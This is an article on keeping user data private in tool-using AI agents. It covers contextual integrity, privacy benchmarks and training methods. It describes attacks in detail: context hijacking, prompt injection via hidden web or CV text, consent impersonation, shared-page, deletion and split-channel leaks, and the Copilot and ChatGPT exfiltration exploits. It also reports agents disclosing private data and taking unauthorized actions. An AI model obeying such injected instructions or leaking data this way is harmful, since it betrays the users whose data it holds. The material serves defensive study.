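# Protecting User Data in AI Agents: Trained Privacy Judgment and System-Level Isolation

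## What a personal agent must decide when it shares user data

A personal agent is a language model that uses tools and a user's data to deal with other people, companies and software on the user's behalf. It can search the user's email, check a calendar, fill in a form or write to a shop. Most of these tasks involve sharing some personal information. For example, a restaurant asks for a name and phone number, and a clinic asks about symptoms. The agent can usually access far more information than any one task requires, so the privacy problem is how to share only what that task needs.

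Developers can rely on the model to judge what is appropriate to share, or they can build the surrounding software so that unneeded data never reaches the model or cannot leave it.

### How a tool-using agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer describes a set of tools to it (search the mailbox, send a message) and writes a program that carries out the model's requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, the two companies' guides for developers, describe essentially the same loop:

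1. The program sends the model a body of text, its context, which contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. Ordinary code runs the call, on the developer's machines or the model provider's. The model itself executes nothing.
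4. The program adds the call and its result to the context and sends everything back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model stops asking for tools.

In this arrangement, a disclosure is text inside a tool call, such as the body of an email. The model writes the message and the code sends it, with no separate check on whether it should go out unless a developer adds one.

After a few rounds, the context may also hold text from very different sources, such as the user's request, a dozen private emails, a web page and a message from a company the user has never dealt with. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explained that a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, so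 any of that text can influence the output. Developers can mark some passages as data, or train the model to give the user's instructions priority. David C expects these measures to lower the risk of prompt injection but doubts they will ever remove it.

### Contextual integrity

Much of the research on agent privacy takes its idea of appropriate data sharing from contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum first developed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) for problems like closed-circuit television and shopper cards. She claimed that each social context has its own norms about which information people may reveal and where it may go next. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a medical visit, where it is appropriate to discuss a patient's physical condition but not their salary.

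*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, with no presumption in favor of withholding it. Judging whether a flow is appropriate requires specifying five things about it.

Suppose a user asks a personal agent to book a hotel. The agent deals with a travel company's own agent, and it holds the user's travel dates, budget, peanut allergy, home address and a psychiatric diagnosis. The five parameters are then:

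- **Subject**, the person the information is about: the user.
- **Sender**: the personal agent, acting for the user.
- **Recipient**: the travel company's agent and, through it, the hotel.
- **Information type**: dates, budget, allergy, address or diagnosis.
- **Transmission principle**, the condition under which the information moves. Common ones are consent, confidence and legal requirement. Here it might be "for this booking, and passed on only to the hotel".

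A change in any one of these can turn a proper disclosure into a violation. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well agents respect privacy norms, describes an agent that is helping John write to his manager and finds in his calendar that he is talking to other companies about a job. Telling the manager would be a serious breach. If the agent had found the same fact in the transcript of a meeting the manager attended, mentioning it would be fine.

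For the hotel booking, ordinary expectations come out roughly as follows.

| | Hotel | Restaurant | Doctor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel dates | Yes | Only the evening of the meal | If they bear on care | Dates of absence |
| Budget | A price range, perhaps | No | No | Only if it pays for the trip |
| Peanut allergy | If it serves food | Yes | Yes | Only if it provides meals |
| Home address | If registration or billing requires it | No | Yes | Yes, for payroll |
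| Psychiatric diagnosis | No | No | Yes, where it bears on care | No |

The bottom row is the easiest to defend. Nissenbaum treats withholding health information from prospective employers as a standard case, and notes that people may judge mental disorders more sensitive than most other conditions. She also argues that confidentiality benefits everyone, because patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to their doctors or stay away, which makes medicine less effective. Other cells are open to dispute. Even the budget, which looks harmless and relevant, calls for some care, because a travel company that learns the most a user would pay has little reason to quote less.

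Every privacy score in this field measures agreement with an answer key, and researchers who write one face the same difficulty. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) had a language model label 26 kinds of personal data as appropriate or inappropriate to share in eight tasks, then checked the labels by hand. The labels marked the home address as inappropriate in every task, including a doctor's appointment, where many clinics would expect it. They marked a job applicant's vacation preferences as appropriate to share with a recruiter, on the grounds that an employer needs certainty when it schedules shifts.

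The theory leaves room for argument. Nissenbaum favors existing norms by default but allows departures from them when a new practice better serves the people affected, wider ethical values and the purposes of the context, as when doctors report infectious diseases to health officials. She has also come close to accepting a sixth parameter, use, which would distinguish a hotel that needs an address for an invoice from one that wants it for advertising.

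### Who decides, and what the decider has read

Someone or something has to apply these norms when the agent shares data. Security depends most on who or what makes that decision and what text they have read by then.

Trained discretion means relying on the acting model's learned judgment about what to disclose. The model that talks to the travel company also holds the user's file, and it decides what to share after reading everything, including messages from the travel company's agent. Bagdasarian and colleagues built a comparison agent that works this way. Its prompts contain the user's whole profile and an instruction to share only what the task needs. For each question, the model reasons about whether an answer is appropriate before replying. A prompt that tells the model to be careful still counts as trained discretion, because the same model has to interpret the prompt and act on it.

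Isolation means setting limits outside the acting model on what data can reach it or leave it. These limits fit naturally at two points in the agent loop. Filtering data before the program assembles the context can keep the diagnosis out of it. A check between the model's tool call and the code that runs it can stop a message that contains the diagnosis.

The component that enforces the limit can itself be a language model. In the AirGapAgent design, a separate model selects the data that the task needs before the conversation starts, based only on the user's request, file and general privacy preference. Its judgment is also learned, and it can be wrong about what a hotel needs. But the travel company cannot persuade it to release more data, because it never sees the company's messages.

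Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) object in *Privacy Conductor* that this still leaves a model to decide who should receive what, so the answer can vary from run to run. Their design is for organizations such as clinics, whose staff retrieve internal documents through a language model, and it uses a gate made of ordinary code. The gate looks up the requester's role and relationship to the patient, along with a label on the document, and applies a policy written by an accountable person or body. It never reads the text of the request, so the wording cannot change the result. The drawback is that someone must have written the right policy beforehand.

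Both designs are isolation in the sense used here because they keep the outsider's words away from the component that makes the decision. That component is a model in one design and code in the other.

### Oversharing, manipulation and prompt injection

An agent can give data to the wrong party even when no one is trying to get it. For example, an agent asked to arrange a quiet room might tell the hotel that the guest has an anxiety disorder, because that fact was in its context and seemed helpful. PrivacyLens measures this kind of oversharing. Shao and colleagues built 493 cases in which an agent had already gathered both relevant and sensitive information, and asked various models to write the final message. They also asked the models directly whether the disclosure would be acceptable. GPT-4 answered that question correctly in 97.57% of cases but still leaked sensitive information in 26.37%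 of its own messages. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are out of date, but the gap is a reason not to treat a model's answers about privacy as evidence of how it will act.

Newer models still disclose private data. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) gave each of 2,533 agents running on GPT-5 and its smaller versions a private human profile and let them post on a simulated social network for 25 simulated days. In one thread that began with a neutral prompt, agents volunteered names, ages, employers and health details. In a separate experiment on seven models, the researchers planted posts that encouraged disclosure to test how much more agents would reveal. Across OpenAI's models, they report violations in 45.3% of cases in the social setting, compared with 19.95% on an earlier single-turn test. These figures come from different benchmarks, so they are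 only roughly comparable.

A conversation partner may also try to manipulate the agent into disclosing data. The travel company's agent, for example, might want the user's diagnosis and simply ask for it. Bagdasarian and colleagues treat a plain request for irrelevant data as a weak form of attack. They reserve the term context hijacking for a third party's attempt to change the agent's understanding of the situation so that disclosure seems appropriate. The travel company's agent might claim that the hotel has a medical team that must know of any condition. Contextual integrity helps explain why this is hard to resist. A model can learn to refuse every request for a bomb recipe, but it can't treat a diagnosis the same way because the user's doctor should have it. An attacker therefore only has to make the conversation look like one with a doctor.

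In a prompt injection, the agent reads content with hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from the user, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade it that sharing the data is appropriate. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. In the hotel case, a line of invisible text on a hotel's web page could tell the agent to paste the user's whole profile into the booking notes. The agent would then be carrying out someone else's order, whereas a hijacked agent is still trying to do what the user wants but has been misled about the circumstances. Real attacks often mix the two. One test message in *AirGapAgent* combines an invented emergency with an explicit instruction to ignore privacy norms.

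### Leak rate, attack success rate and utility

The leak rate is either the share of protected items that reached someone who should not have them, or the share of test runs in which at least one item did. If an agent guards ten items in each run and each has an independent 3% chance of leaking, the leak rate is 3% by item and about 26% by run. PrivacyLens counts by run, and treats a message as a leak if a reader could infer even one sensitive item from it. Bagdasarian and colleagues count by item, and report the share of improper questions on which the agent withheld the data rather than the share on which it disclosed them.

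The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the attacker achieved its goal. It applies to manipulation and injection, but it doesn't cover information an agent shares without being asked.

Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, or how well it completes them. Bagdasarian and colleagues measure it as the proportion of task-relevant information that the agent hands over. Shao and colleagues have a language model grade each final message for helpfulness from 0 to 3.

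An agent that refuses every request has a leak rate and an attack success rate of zero, but it also completes no tasks. Bagdasarian and colleagues count a refusal, or even an invented answer, as successful resistance to an attack. That is reasonable for measuring resistance, but it is not enough on its own to evaluate an agent. *Privacy Conductor* counts refusing a proper request as a violation, which it calls an "over-block". This fits the theory that privacy is the appropriate flow of information, under which blocking an allergy warning is a failure of privacy as well as of service.

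One repair is to count leaks only among runs in which the agent was of some use. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts this measure from PrivacyLens, for the stated reason that models which refuse to respond are safe only in a technical sense. The adjusted leak rate is

$$\text{LR}_h = \frac{\text{helpful runs that leak}}{\text{all helpful runs}}$$

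where "helpful" means a grade of 2 or 3. The adjustment can reverse a result. When Shao and colleagues added privacy instructions to the prompt of zephyr-7b-beta, a small open model, its plain leak rate fell from 24.14% to 19.27%. Its average helpfulness fell as well, from 1.85 to 1.55, and among helpful runs the leak rate rose slightly, from 33.44% to 34.88%. The apparent gain in privacy came from doing the job badly more often.

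The adjusted rate is undefined (zero divided by zero) for an agent that refuses everything, and it gives a perfect score to an agent that completes only one booking in a hundred but leaks nothing in that one, so it should be reported with the number of helpful runs. The helpfulness grading is also less reliable than the leak detection. Agreement with human raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.56 for helpfulness and 0.82 for leaks. The leak count also misses some indirect disclosures. One model avoided writing out private details but told the recipient to look at the user's Notion page.

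High utility can be misleading in the same way as a low leak rate. In tests by Bagdasarian and colleagues, GPT-4 had the full user profile. When the third party asked plainly, the model shared 79.6% of the task-relevant data (its utility) and protected 93.8% of the other data. Under context hijacking, its utility rose to 100%, but it protected only 31.4% of the other data.

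## How outside parties get an agent to disclose data

GPT-4's drop to 31.4% comes from the 2024 experiments that introduced context hijacking, and the other models tested did little better. Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, protected 94.4% of private data when a third party asked for it plainly, but only 45.2% when the third party added a made-up justification to the same question. Gemini Pro fell from 95.7% to 37.6%, and Mistral Large from 88.9% to 34.8%. All four models are now obsolete, but later attacks build on the same idea.

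Bagdasarian and colleagues allowed the attacker a single question. They assumed it knew the agent's instructions, its task and the names of the fields in the user's profile (age, medications, address), but not what the fields contained. A language model then invented reasons why the task might require each field. In their notation, $q$ is the third party's question, $t$ the user's task, $U$ the user's data and $u$ the item the attacker wants. A successful attack on the agent $A$ looks like this:

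$$A(q,t,U)=\varnothing \qquad\text{but}\qquad A(q^*,t,U)=u$$

For the same user task, the agent withholds the item when the third party asks for it plainly but discloses it when the third party asks $q^*$ instead. The agent decides what is appropriate to share from a description of the situation, and it assumes the description is true even though the third party wrote part of it. The models accepted some very unlikely descriptions, including one of an alien invasion during a restaurant booking.

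The 45.2% figure comes from the easier part of the test, which left out the most debatable fields and tasks. On the full set, Gemini Ultra's protection fell from 88.5% to 33.1%.

### Requests that sound like ordinary business

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tests inconspicuous requests that fit the conversation around them. In this benchmark, a personal agent plans a trip, buys a home or arranges insurance with the help of a service provider's malicious agent. The conversation runs over several turns, and the provider's agent has a catalog of 158 to 184 options, so it can be useful while it attacks.

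The benchmark contains 864 attacks on 12 invented users. Of these, 611 seek private information. The other 253, which the researchers call security attacks, aim to make the agent do something the user did not authorize, such as cancel an insurance policy, send a harmful email or accept an expensive upgrade.

Gomaa and colleagues sort private information into three tiers by how closely it relates to the task. Suppose an AI agent is helping a couple buy a home and has read their email. The job title of one partner's father is unrelated to the purchase. The couple's fertility appointment is related, because it affects how much space they want, but it is private and the estate agent doesn't need to know about it. Their need for two or three bedrooms is related and useful, so the AI agent should share it without revealing the family plans behind it. For this last tier, an attack succeeds if the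 AI agent discloses the raw details when a general statement would have been enough.

The table below gives the results for travel planning, the only domain in which the researchers ran all seven models. The last column is the share of the required plan that the agent completed during the privacy attacks.

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Plan completed |
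|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

Across all three domains, privacy attacks succeeded 84.7% of the time against GPT-5, 72.9% against Claude Sonnet 4, 60.4% against o3-mini and 37.9% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. These 2025 models had no added defense, so the numbers are most useful as a baseline for judging defenses on the same test.

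The table only loosely supports Gomaa and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models leak more. Grok 3 completed more of the plan than GPT-5 and leaked less, while o3-mini completed less than Gemini 2.5 Flash and leaked about twice as much. The difference between the two attack columns is clearer. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never took an unauthorized action on the travel tasks but disclosed private data in more than half of the attacks, so a model that is good at refusing harmful actions may still leak information.

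Attacks succeeded more often when the data was relevant to the agent's task. In the insurance tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked in 94.1% of attacks on related and useful data, 83.2% on related but private data and 57.7% on unrelated data. Attacks on health information succeeded 96.2% of the time in insurance and 50.0% in real estate. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since an agent that must discuss a subject has more chances to say too much about it. But that can't explain the 57.7% leak rate for unrelated data.

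The researchers read seven of the conversations closely to see why these attacks worked. In a typical one, the provider's agent recommended places to climb and dive, then in the next turn asked for the traveler's medical insurance number, which it said the activity operators needed for clearance. Other requests cited standard procedures, liability rules or a recent change in policy. The requests tended to come in the second or third turn, when an itinerary was already in place and refusing would have delayed the booking.

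An agent can't identify such a message by its wording, because an honest diving center may well want a medical form and would ask for it in much the same language. The request is improper only if the claimed requirement is false, which the agent can't determine from the conversation alone. It would have to ask which operator has the rule and check with that operator. In the conversations the researchers examined, the agent never did this. It passed the claim on as fact, looked up the data and forwarded it.

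The agents also gave far more detail than even a sincere request called for. One agent, asked about recent purchases of outdoor gear, sent the date, price, shop and town of each purchase. It could have replied just that the traveler owned climbing and diving equipment.

The test was harsh in one respect because the agents had no trusted source for checking a provider's claims. A deployed agent that has such a source and uses it might do better.

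### Evolving attacks and defenses against each other

People wrote or supervised the ConVerse attacks, so the benchmark covers only tactics that someone thought of. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) automates the search for new ones. Its method, which later work calls SPR, simulates three agents. A data subject shares something sensitive with a data sender, and a data recipient then tries to get it from the sender. The agents communicate through mock versions of Gmail, Facebook, Messenger and Notion (a shared notes and documents app). A leak counts only if the sender transmits the information.

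The search alternates between attack and defense. In an attack phase, the sender's instructions stay fixed while a language model reads transcripts of earlier attempts and rewrites the recipient's instructions to extract more data. Thirty of these searches run in parallel, and when one finds a better attack, it shares the transcripts with the rest. In a defense phase, the attacks stay fixed while the language model rewrites the sender's instructions, which have to work in every scenario.

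Zhang and Yang score each run by leak velocity, which rewards an attacker for speed as well as success:

$$s=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{\log l_i}{\log(l_i+1)}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of sensitive items and $l_i$ is the number of the sender's action in which item $i$ first leaked. An item contributes 1 if it leaks in the first action, 0.37 if in the second, 0.21 if in the third, and 0 if it never leaks. Because later leaks count for less, the score is usually somewhat lower than the leak rate.

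In the five initial scenarios, the recipient simply asked for the information, and the sender, running on GPT-4.1-mini, had general instructions to protect privacy. Average leak velocity was 3.4%. The search then found that leak velocity rose to 76.0% when the recipient claimed that the data subject had already consented and that the matter was urgent. The defense search responded with instructions to confirm consent with the data subject before sharing anything, which reduced leak velocity to 2.5%.

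In the next attack, the recipient got around the consent rule by sending a message that claimed to come from the data subject and gave consent, then following up under its own name. Leak velocity rose to 42.2%, even though the fake message came from the recipient's own account. The rule depended on the agent checking who was giving consent.

The last defense is a state machine, a procedure with fixed stages and rules for moving between them. The agent must verify the sender's identity at each stage, ask the data subject for consent and wait for a reply from the right account. This brought leak velocity down to 7.1%, and Zhang and Yang struggled to find another attack that would raise it.

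The defense also worked on 100 other scenarios, where the strongest version of the impersonation attack scored 32.4% against the consent rule and 4.9% against the identity check. However, its effectiveness depended on the model. With GPT-4.1 as the sender, leak velocity under the impersonation attack was zero. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano barely improved (from 17.1% to 16.1%), probably because it could not reliably follow such detailed instructions.

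In a small test outside the simulation, Zhang and Yang tried the impersonation attack on GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Atlas browser, using a live Outlook account. The agent disclosed a mental health diagnosis in three of five trials. It did not have the identity-check instructions, so the test shows that the weakness exists in a real product but not how well the defense would work there.

### Disclosures that do not look like disclosures

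The SPR search found no other attack, but it only rewrote the instructions of an agent whose stated goal was to obtain information by asking for it. Its result therefore does not show that a sufficiently careful prompt solves the problem. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a third party can avoid the identity check altogether. The procedure starts only if the model recognizes a message as a request for information. Otherwise, no check runs, however strict the later stages are.

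Three attacks target this weakness using ordinary messages and shared documents. In the running example, an agent holds a man's mental health diagnosis and his former wife wants it.

The shared-work attack (the paper's "Collaborative Workspace Lure") presents the disclosure as a contribution to a joint task. The third party sets up a shared page with some sections already filled in and a blank one for the agent's professional notes. The agent fills in the blank section with what it knows about the man's health. The attack shows that a disclosure doesn't have to begin with someone asking for information.

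In the deletion attack ("Semantic Obfuscation Attack"), the third party gives the agent a list of true and false statements about the man and asks it to clean up the list by removing any that don't match its records. The agent deletes the false ones, which tells the third party that the rest are true. A filter that checks the agent's writing for sensitive content misses this, because the agent only deletes text. The third party has to supply plausible statements, so the attack can confirm suspicions but can't reveal a fact the third party hasn't thought of.

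In the split-channel attack ("Channel Decoupling Attack"), the attacker emails the agent and asks it to reply with one word when a task is done, leaving out any details. The attacker asks for the full account on a shared page. The email thread looks harmless, and the attack relies on the agent not connecting it with what it writes on the page.

Shim and colleagues ran each attack three times on each of 105 scenarios from the SPR benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent and DeepSeek-R1 judging what had leaked. They compared several defenses that consist only of instructions in the agent's prompt. The table shows the percentage of sensitive items that leaked, except in the last row, which shows the percentage of harmless requests, such as a request for general advice, that the agent handled successfully.

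| | Consent rule (SPR's first defense) | Identity check (SPR's second) | Revised identity check (SPR's third) | PrivacyLens privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR impersonation attack | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 14.3 |
| SPR's third attack | 3.6 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 32.5 |
| Shared work | 31.8 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 89.9 |
| Deletion | 54.7 | 75.6 | 69.7 | 67.7 |
| Split channel | 13.3 | 43.8 | 39.7 | 43.8 |
| Harmless requests completed | 75.9 | 44.7 | 60.7 | 56.8 |

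Against the identity check, the new attacks leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the SPR attacks. (One passage of the paper gives 38.5% instead of 43.8% for the split-channel attack.) As the first two columns show, the identity check did better than the consent rule against the attacks that the search had already found, but it leaked more under every new attack and completed far fewer harmless requests. Shim and colleagues suggest that it leaked more under the split-channel attack partly because the consent rule applied broadly to anything the agent sent out, whereas the identity check was triggered only by a particular kind of message. Optimizing the prompt against known attacks had made it more specialized.

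The results do not seem to depend on a particular model. Against the identity check, the shared-work attack leaked 59.2% of items with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent and 61.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replacing the judge changed the original 52.2% leak rate by less than two points. The attack also worked through Google Slides and Slack, although the leak rate against the identity check fell to 34.7% in one of those tests.

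A second model that checks the first is also vulnerable if it reads the same material. The researchers tried the deletion attack on live Gmail and Notion accounts against PrivacyChecker, a defense in which a language model reviews the agent's actions and advises whether each transfer of information is appropriate. At least one item leaked in 48% of runs. The reviewing model approved the transfer as part of coordinating the man's treatment, a description it had taken from the attacker's page.

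Shim and colleagues conclude that a model reading attacker-controlled text should not decide whether a privacy check applies, and they propose FlowSeal, a defense that enforces the check outside the agent. Their evidence is strong against prompt-based defenses but weaker against trained discretion in general, because they tested no model with privacy training and all their agents date from 2025. A better model might recognize that filling in a shared page discloses information to its readers, but it would have to recognize every other indirect form of disclosure too, including ones nobody has described yet.

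### Influence from other agents

An agent can also become more likely to disclose private information because of how other agents around it behave. In the simulated social network described earlier, Priyanshu and colleagues found that a reply disclosed private information 12.8% of the time when the previous reply in the thread had done so, and 1.6% of the time when it had not. The rate for all replies was 1.8%.

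The paper calls this social contagion and describes it as an eightfold increase, although its introduction puts it at 5.1 times. Some of the increase may reflect the topic. More than 16% of contributions in the community for introductions leaked something, compared with under 2% in communities about agent memory and tools, so a reply that follows a leak is more likely to be in a thread where agents were going to talk about their users anyway. Comparing each reply with the network-wide average does not separate the effect of topic from imitation.

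If even part of the effect is imitation, an attacker can use it without contacting the target, just by publishing posts in which other agents chat freely about their users. The researchers planted such posts in a frozen copy of the network, gave them enough votes to appear prominently, and showed them to one agent at a time. The experiment used five levels of exposure, including one with no planted posts.

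The researchers also tested whether explicitly telling the agent to keep the user's information private would prevent leaks in this setting. The instruction cut the number of posts and replies that leaked data by about four-fifths with GPT-5 (from 2,296 to 482), but by only about a fifth with GPT-4o (from 2,624 to 2,102) and about a quarter with GPT-5-mini (from 2,889 to 2,194). A small language model detected the leaks, and the researchers advise treating their counts as an upper bound.

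### Flaws in deployed assistants

Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their tests, partly because models have become better at resisting it. They cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol fails against it one-sixth as often as a production model from four months earlier. Even so, security researchers found ways in 2026 to get private data out of widely used assistants that relied on instructions planted by an outsider.

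In August 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed a chain of flaws in Microsoft Copilot that it named CoSnitch. According to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft Copilot svela dati sensibili*, the researchers began by asking Copilot why it could not run commands without the user's consent. Its answers to follow-up questions revealed an undocumented setting that made Copilot run a prompt automatically when someone opened a web link. An attacker could send a victim a link containing instructions. One click opened Copilot in the victim's logged-in session and ran the instructions, with access to connected services such as Gmail, Google Drive and the calendar.

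The software treated the text in the link as if the user had typed it. The attacker could also make Copilot store the instructions in its memory so that they would run again later. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers on August 18. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives the vulnerability's public number as CVE-2026-24301.

ChatGPT runs code for a user in a container, a sealed-off environment that should not be able to communicate with other users' containers. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how Check Point Research, another security company, got around this isolation. The containers had no direct internet access, so they all fetched software packages through one internal service. That service let a container attach notes to a package, and containers belonging to other accounts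 could read those notes.

An attacker could leave instructions in those notes and then get the victim to open a shared conversation containing a prompt for ChatGPT to read them. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT read the instructions, fetched email data from the victim's Gmail account and sent it to the attacker's session through the same notes, while giving the victim a normal reply. OpenAI has since blocked this attack.

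Better judgment by the model might have stopped the theft, since ChatGPT followed instructions its user never gave. The separation between containers should also have stopped it, whatever the model did, but that separation failed because every container could write to a service that the others could read.

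## Training a model to keep user data private, and how it holds under attack

Shim and colleagues attacked agents protected only by written instructions. A developer who can change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, can also train the model to disclose less. During training, the model writes replies to invented situations, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. This adds no new component to run alongside the agent, and the trained model still reads the user's file and the third party's messages together, so any gain has to come from better decisions by the model.

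### Four ways to score a reply

*Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* introduced a method called CI-RL, which scores replies by keyword. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of copying correct answers. GPT-4 wrote 729 short scenarios for it, and 590 of them served as training data. Each scenario contains a task, some details the task requires and some that would be inappropriate to share, all mixed together under neutral labels. The model writes out its reasoning and then its reply, and ordinary code computes the reward $R$ from the reply:

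$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the format is wrong}\\[4pt] \dfrac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|}-\dfrac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$A$ is the set of required keywords and $D$ the set of restricted ones. "Present" marks those that appear in the reply.

Suppose an agent is writing to a hotel. The required details are the guest's name, travel dates and peanut allergy. The restricted ones are the guest's maximum budget, home address and psychiatric diagnosis. The agent gives the name and dates, forgets the allergy, and asks for a quiet room because the guest has panic disorder. The reply contains two of the three required details and one of the three restricted ones:

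$$R=\frac{2}{3}-\frac{1}{3}=\frac{1}{3}$$

Adding the allergy and dropping the diagnosis would raise the score to 1. A reply that gives the hotel no details or all of them scores 0. The training algorithm compares several replies to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the other replies in the group scored 0, training would make the reply that reveals the diagnosis more likely.

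The reward also counts every restricted detail equally, so leaking the diagnosis lowers it no more than leaking the budget. It misses paraphrases too, since a reply that mentions the guest's weekly visits to a psychiatrist might contain none of the restricted keywords. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026), a dissertation by CI-RL's lead author, calls the keyword reward simple and auditable but coarse.

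*PrivAct* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) punishes leaks much more heavily. One model drafts a reply, a second criticizes the draft and a third revises it. Each stage produces four alternatives for each input, which makes 64 final replies per scenario, and a language model grades these for leaks and helpfulness. Each draft or criticism receives the average score of the final replies that came from it. The critic and the reviser then undergo preference training, which uses pairs of texts and raises the probability of the better-scoring text relative to the worse one.

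With $L$ as the share of sensitive items leaked and $H$ as helpfulness from 0 to 1, their reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}-\min\left(\sqrt{L}+H^2+b_1,\;1\right) & \text{if } L>0\\[4pt] b_2+(1-b_2)H^2 & \text{if } L=0\end{cases}$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants that the developer sets. The hotel reply leaks a third of the sensitive items. If its helpfulness is 2/3 and $b_1$ is 0, the sum in the first line is about 1.02, so the reply scores −1, the worst possible result. CI-RL gave the same reply a positive score. Under this reward, a helpful reply that leaks does worse than an unhelpful one that leaks equally, which stops the model from making up for a disclosure by being useful.

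Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) object in *PrivacyAlign* that both methods reduce privacy to lists of items that a language model wrote in advance. They asked 599 people to compare pairs of agent messages from 1,350 invented scenarios and say what each message leaked, what it left out and which was better. During training, a judge model reads people's comments on a scenario before comparing new replies for that scenario. Training penalizes replies much shorter than the ones people saw, because a model could otherwise protect data by saying almost nothing.

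*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an opponent to find leaks. In its negotiation and service scenarios, a second language model plays the other party. It can't see the user's private record, but it reads the agent's reply and writes down what it can work out about the user. A judge compares those guesses with the protected facts, giving more weight to the more damaging facts. The reward is $R=U-0.5L$, where $U$ measures progress on the user's task and $L$ is the weighted share of protected facts that the opponent recovered. This can catch the psychiatrist paraphrase, since the opponent only has to draw the obvious conclusion. When the researchers removed the guessing step and had a judge check replies directly against the protected facts, the trained model's leakage was 22.6 percentage points higher.

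### What the trained models achieved

The table shows one model from each project. The projects used different scenarios and measures, so the leak figures can be compared only within a row.

| Method and model | What the leak figure counts | Leaks before and after training | Task performance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI-RL, Qwen2.5-7B | PrivacyLens replies that leak | 50.3% to 33.7% | Helpfulness 1.99 to 2.08 (out of 3) |
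| PrivAct, Mistral-7B | PrivacyLens replies that leak | 20.0% to 11.4% | Helpfulness 0.84 to 0.86 (out of 1) |
| PrivacyAlign, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | Replies that leak | 56.1% to 28.6% | Replies missing needed details 53.4% to 51.2% |
| Loyal Agents, Llama-3.1-8B | Weighted share of protected facts recovered | 37.0% to 5.6% | Task utility 58.1% to 62.8% |

All four models leaked less after training without getting worse at their tasks, which is good evidence that training improves discretion in ordinary use. But prompting alone can achieve some of the gain. An instruction to reason about contextual integrity lowered the Qwen model's leak rate to 44.8%, and a prompt about loyalty to the user lowered the Llama model's to 19.3%.

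The amount of improvement also depends on $b_2$, the score that the PrivAct formula gives a reply that leaks nothing and helps no one. With $b_2$ at 0, Llama-3.1-8B became more helpful but leaked in 12.1% of replies, up from 9.7% before training. With $b_2$ at 0.45, it leaked in 6.3% and lost most of the added helpfulness. The 12.32-point reduction that Cheng and colleagues emphasize is relative to a different privacy system built from several agents. Relative to the same Mistral model before training, the reduction was 8.6 points.

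Tamber and colleagues count a reply as clean if it neither leaks nor omits something the task needs. Their training raised the Nemotron model's clean rate from 19.1% to 32.6%. Training the same model with CI-RL brought the rate to 21.9%, mainly because the model left out more of what the task needed. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, produced clean replies 63.2% of the time, and 70.7% with privacy instructions, though it still leaked in 14.5% of cases. Leaks are probably less common in everyday use than these results suggest, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which an agent had already leaked.

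Two annotators agreed only 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked, which also limits how well any model can score on such a test.

None of the four projects tested its models against an adaptive adversary, one that studies how the agent responds and changes its approach to extract more information. CI-RL, PrivAct and PrivacyAlign had no adversary in their main tests. The agent had a legitimate message to write and sensitive facts in its context, as in the oversharing cases described earlier. Huang and colleagues came closest, but their opponent's weights were fixed, and they scored one reply at a time.

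They did test the trained agents against an opponent not used in training, Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3-4B kept 86.5% of its reduction in leakage and Llama-3.1-8B kept 82.5%, so what the agents learned was evidently not specific to one opponent. However, the new opponent wasn't looking for weaknesses in the trained agents either.

### When the attacker supplies the evidence

The main objection to trained discretion is that the same model reads a third party's message and decides what that party may know, so the message is an input to the privacy check. The mechanism that enforces privacy is therefore also the system's attack surface, meaning the points where an attacker can feed something into it.

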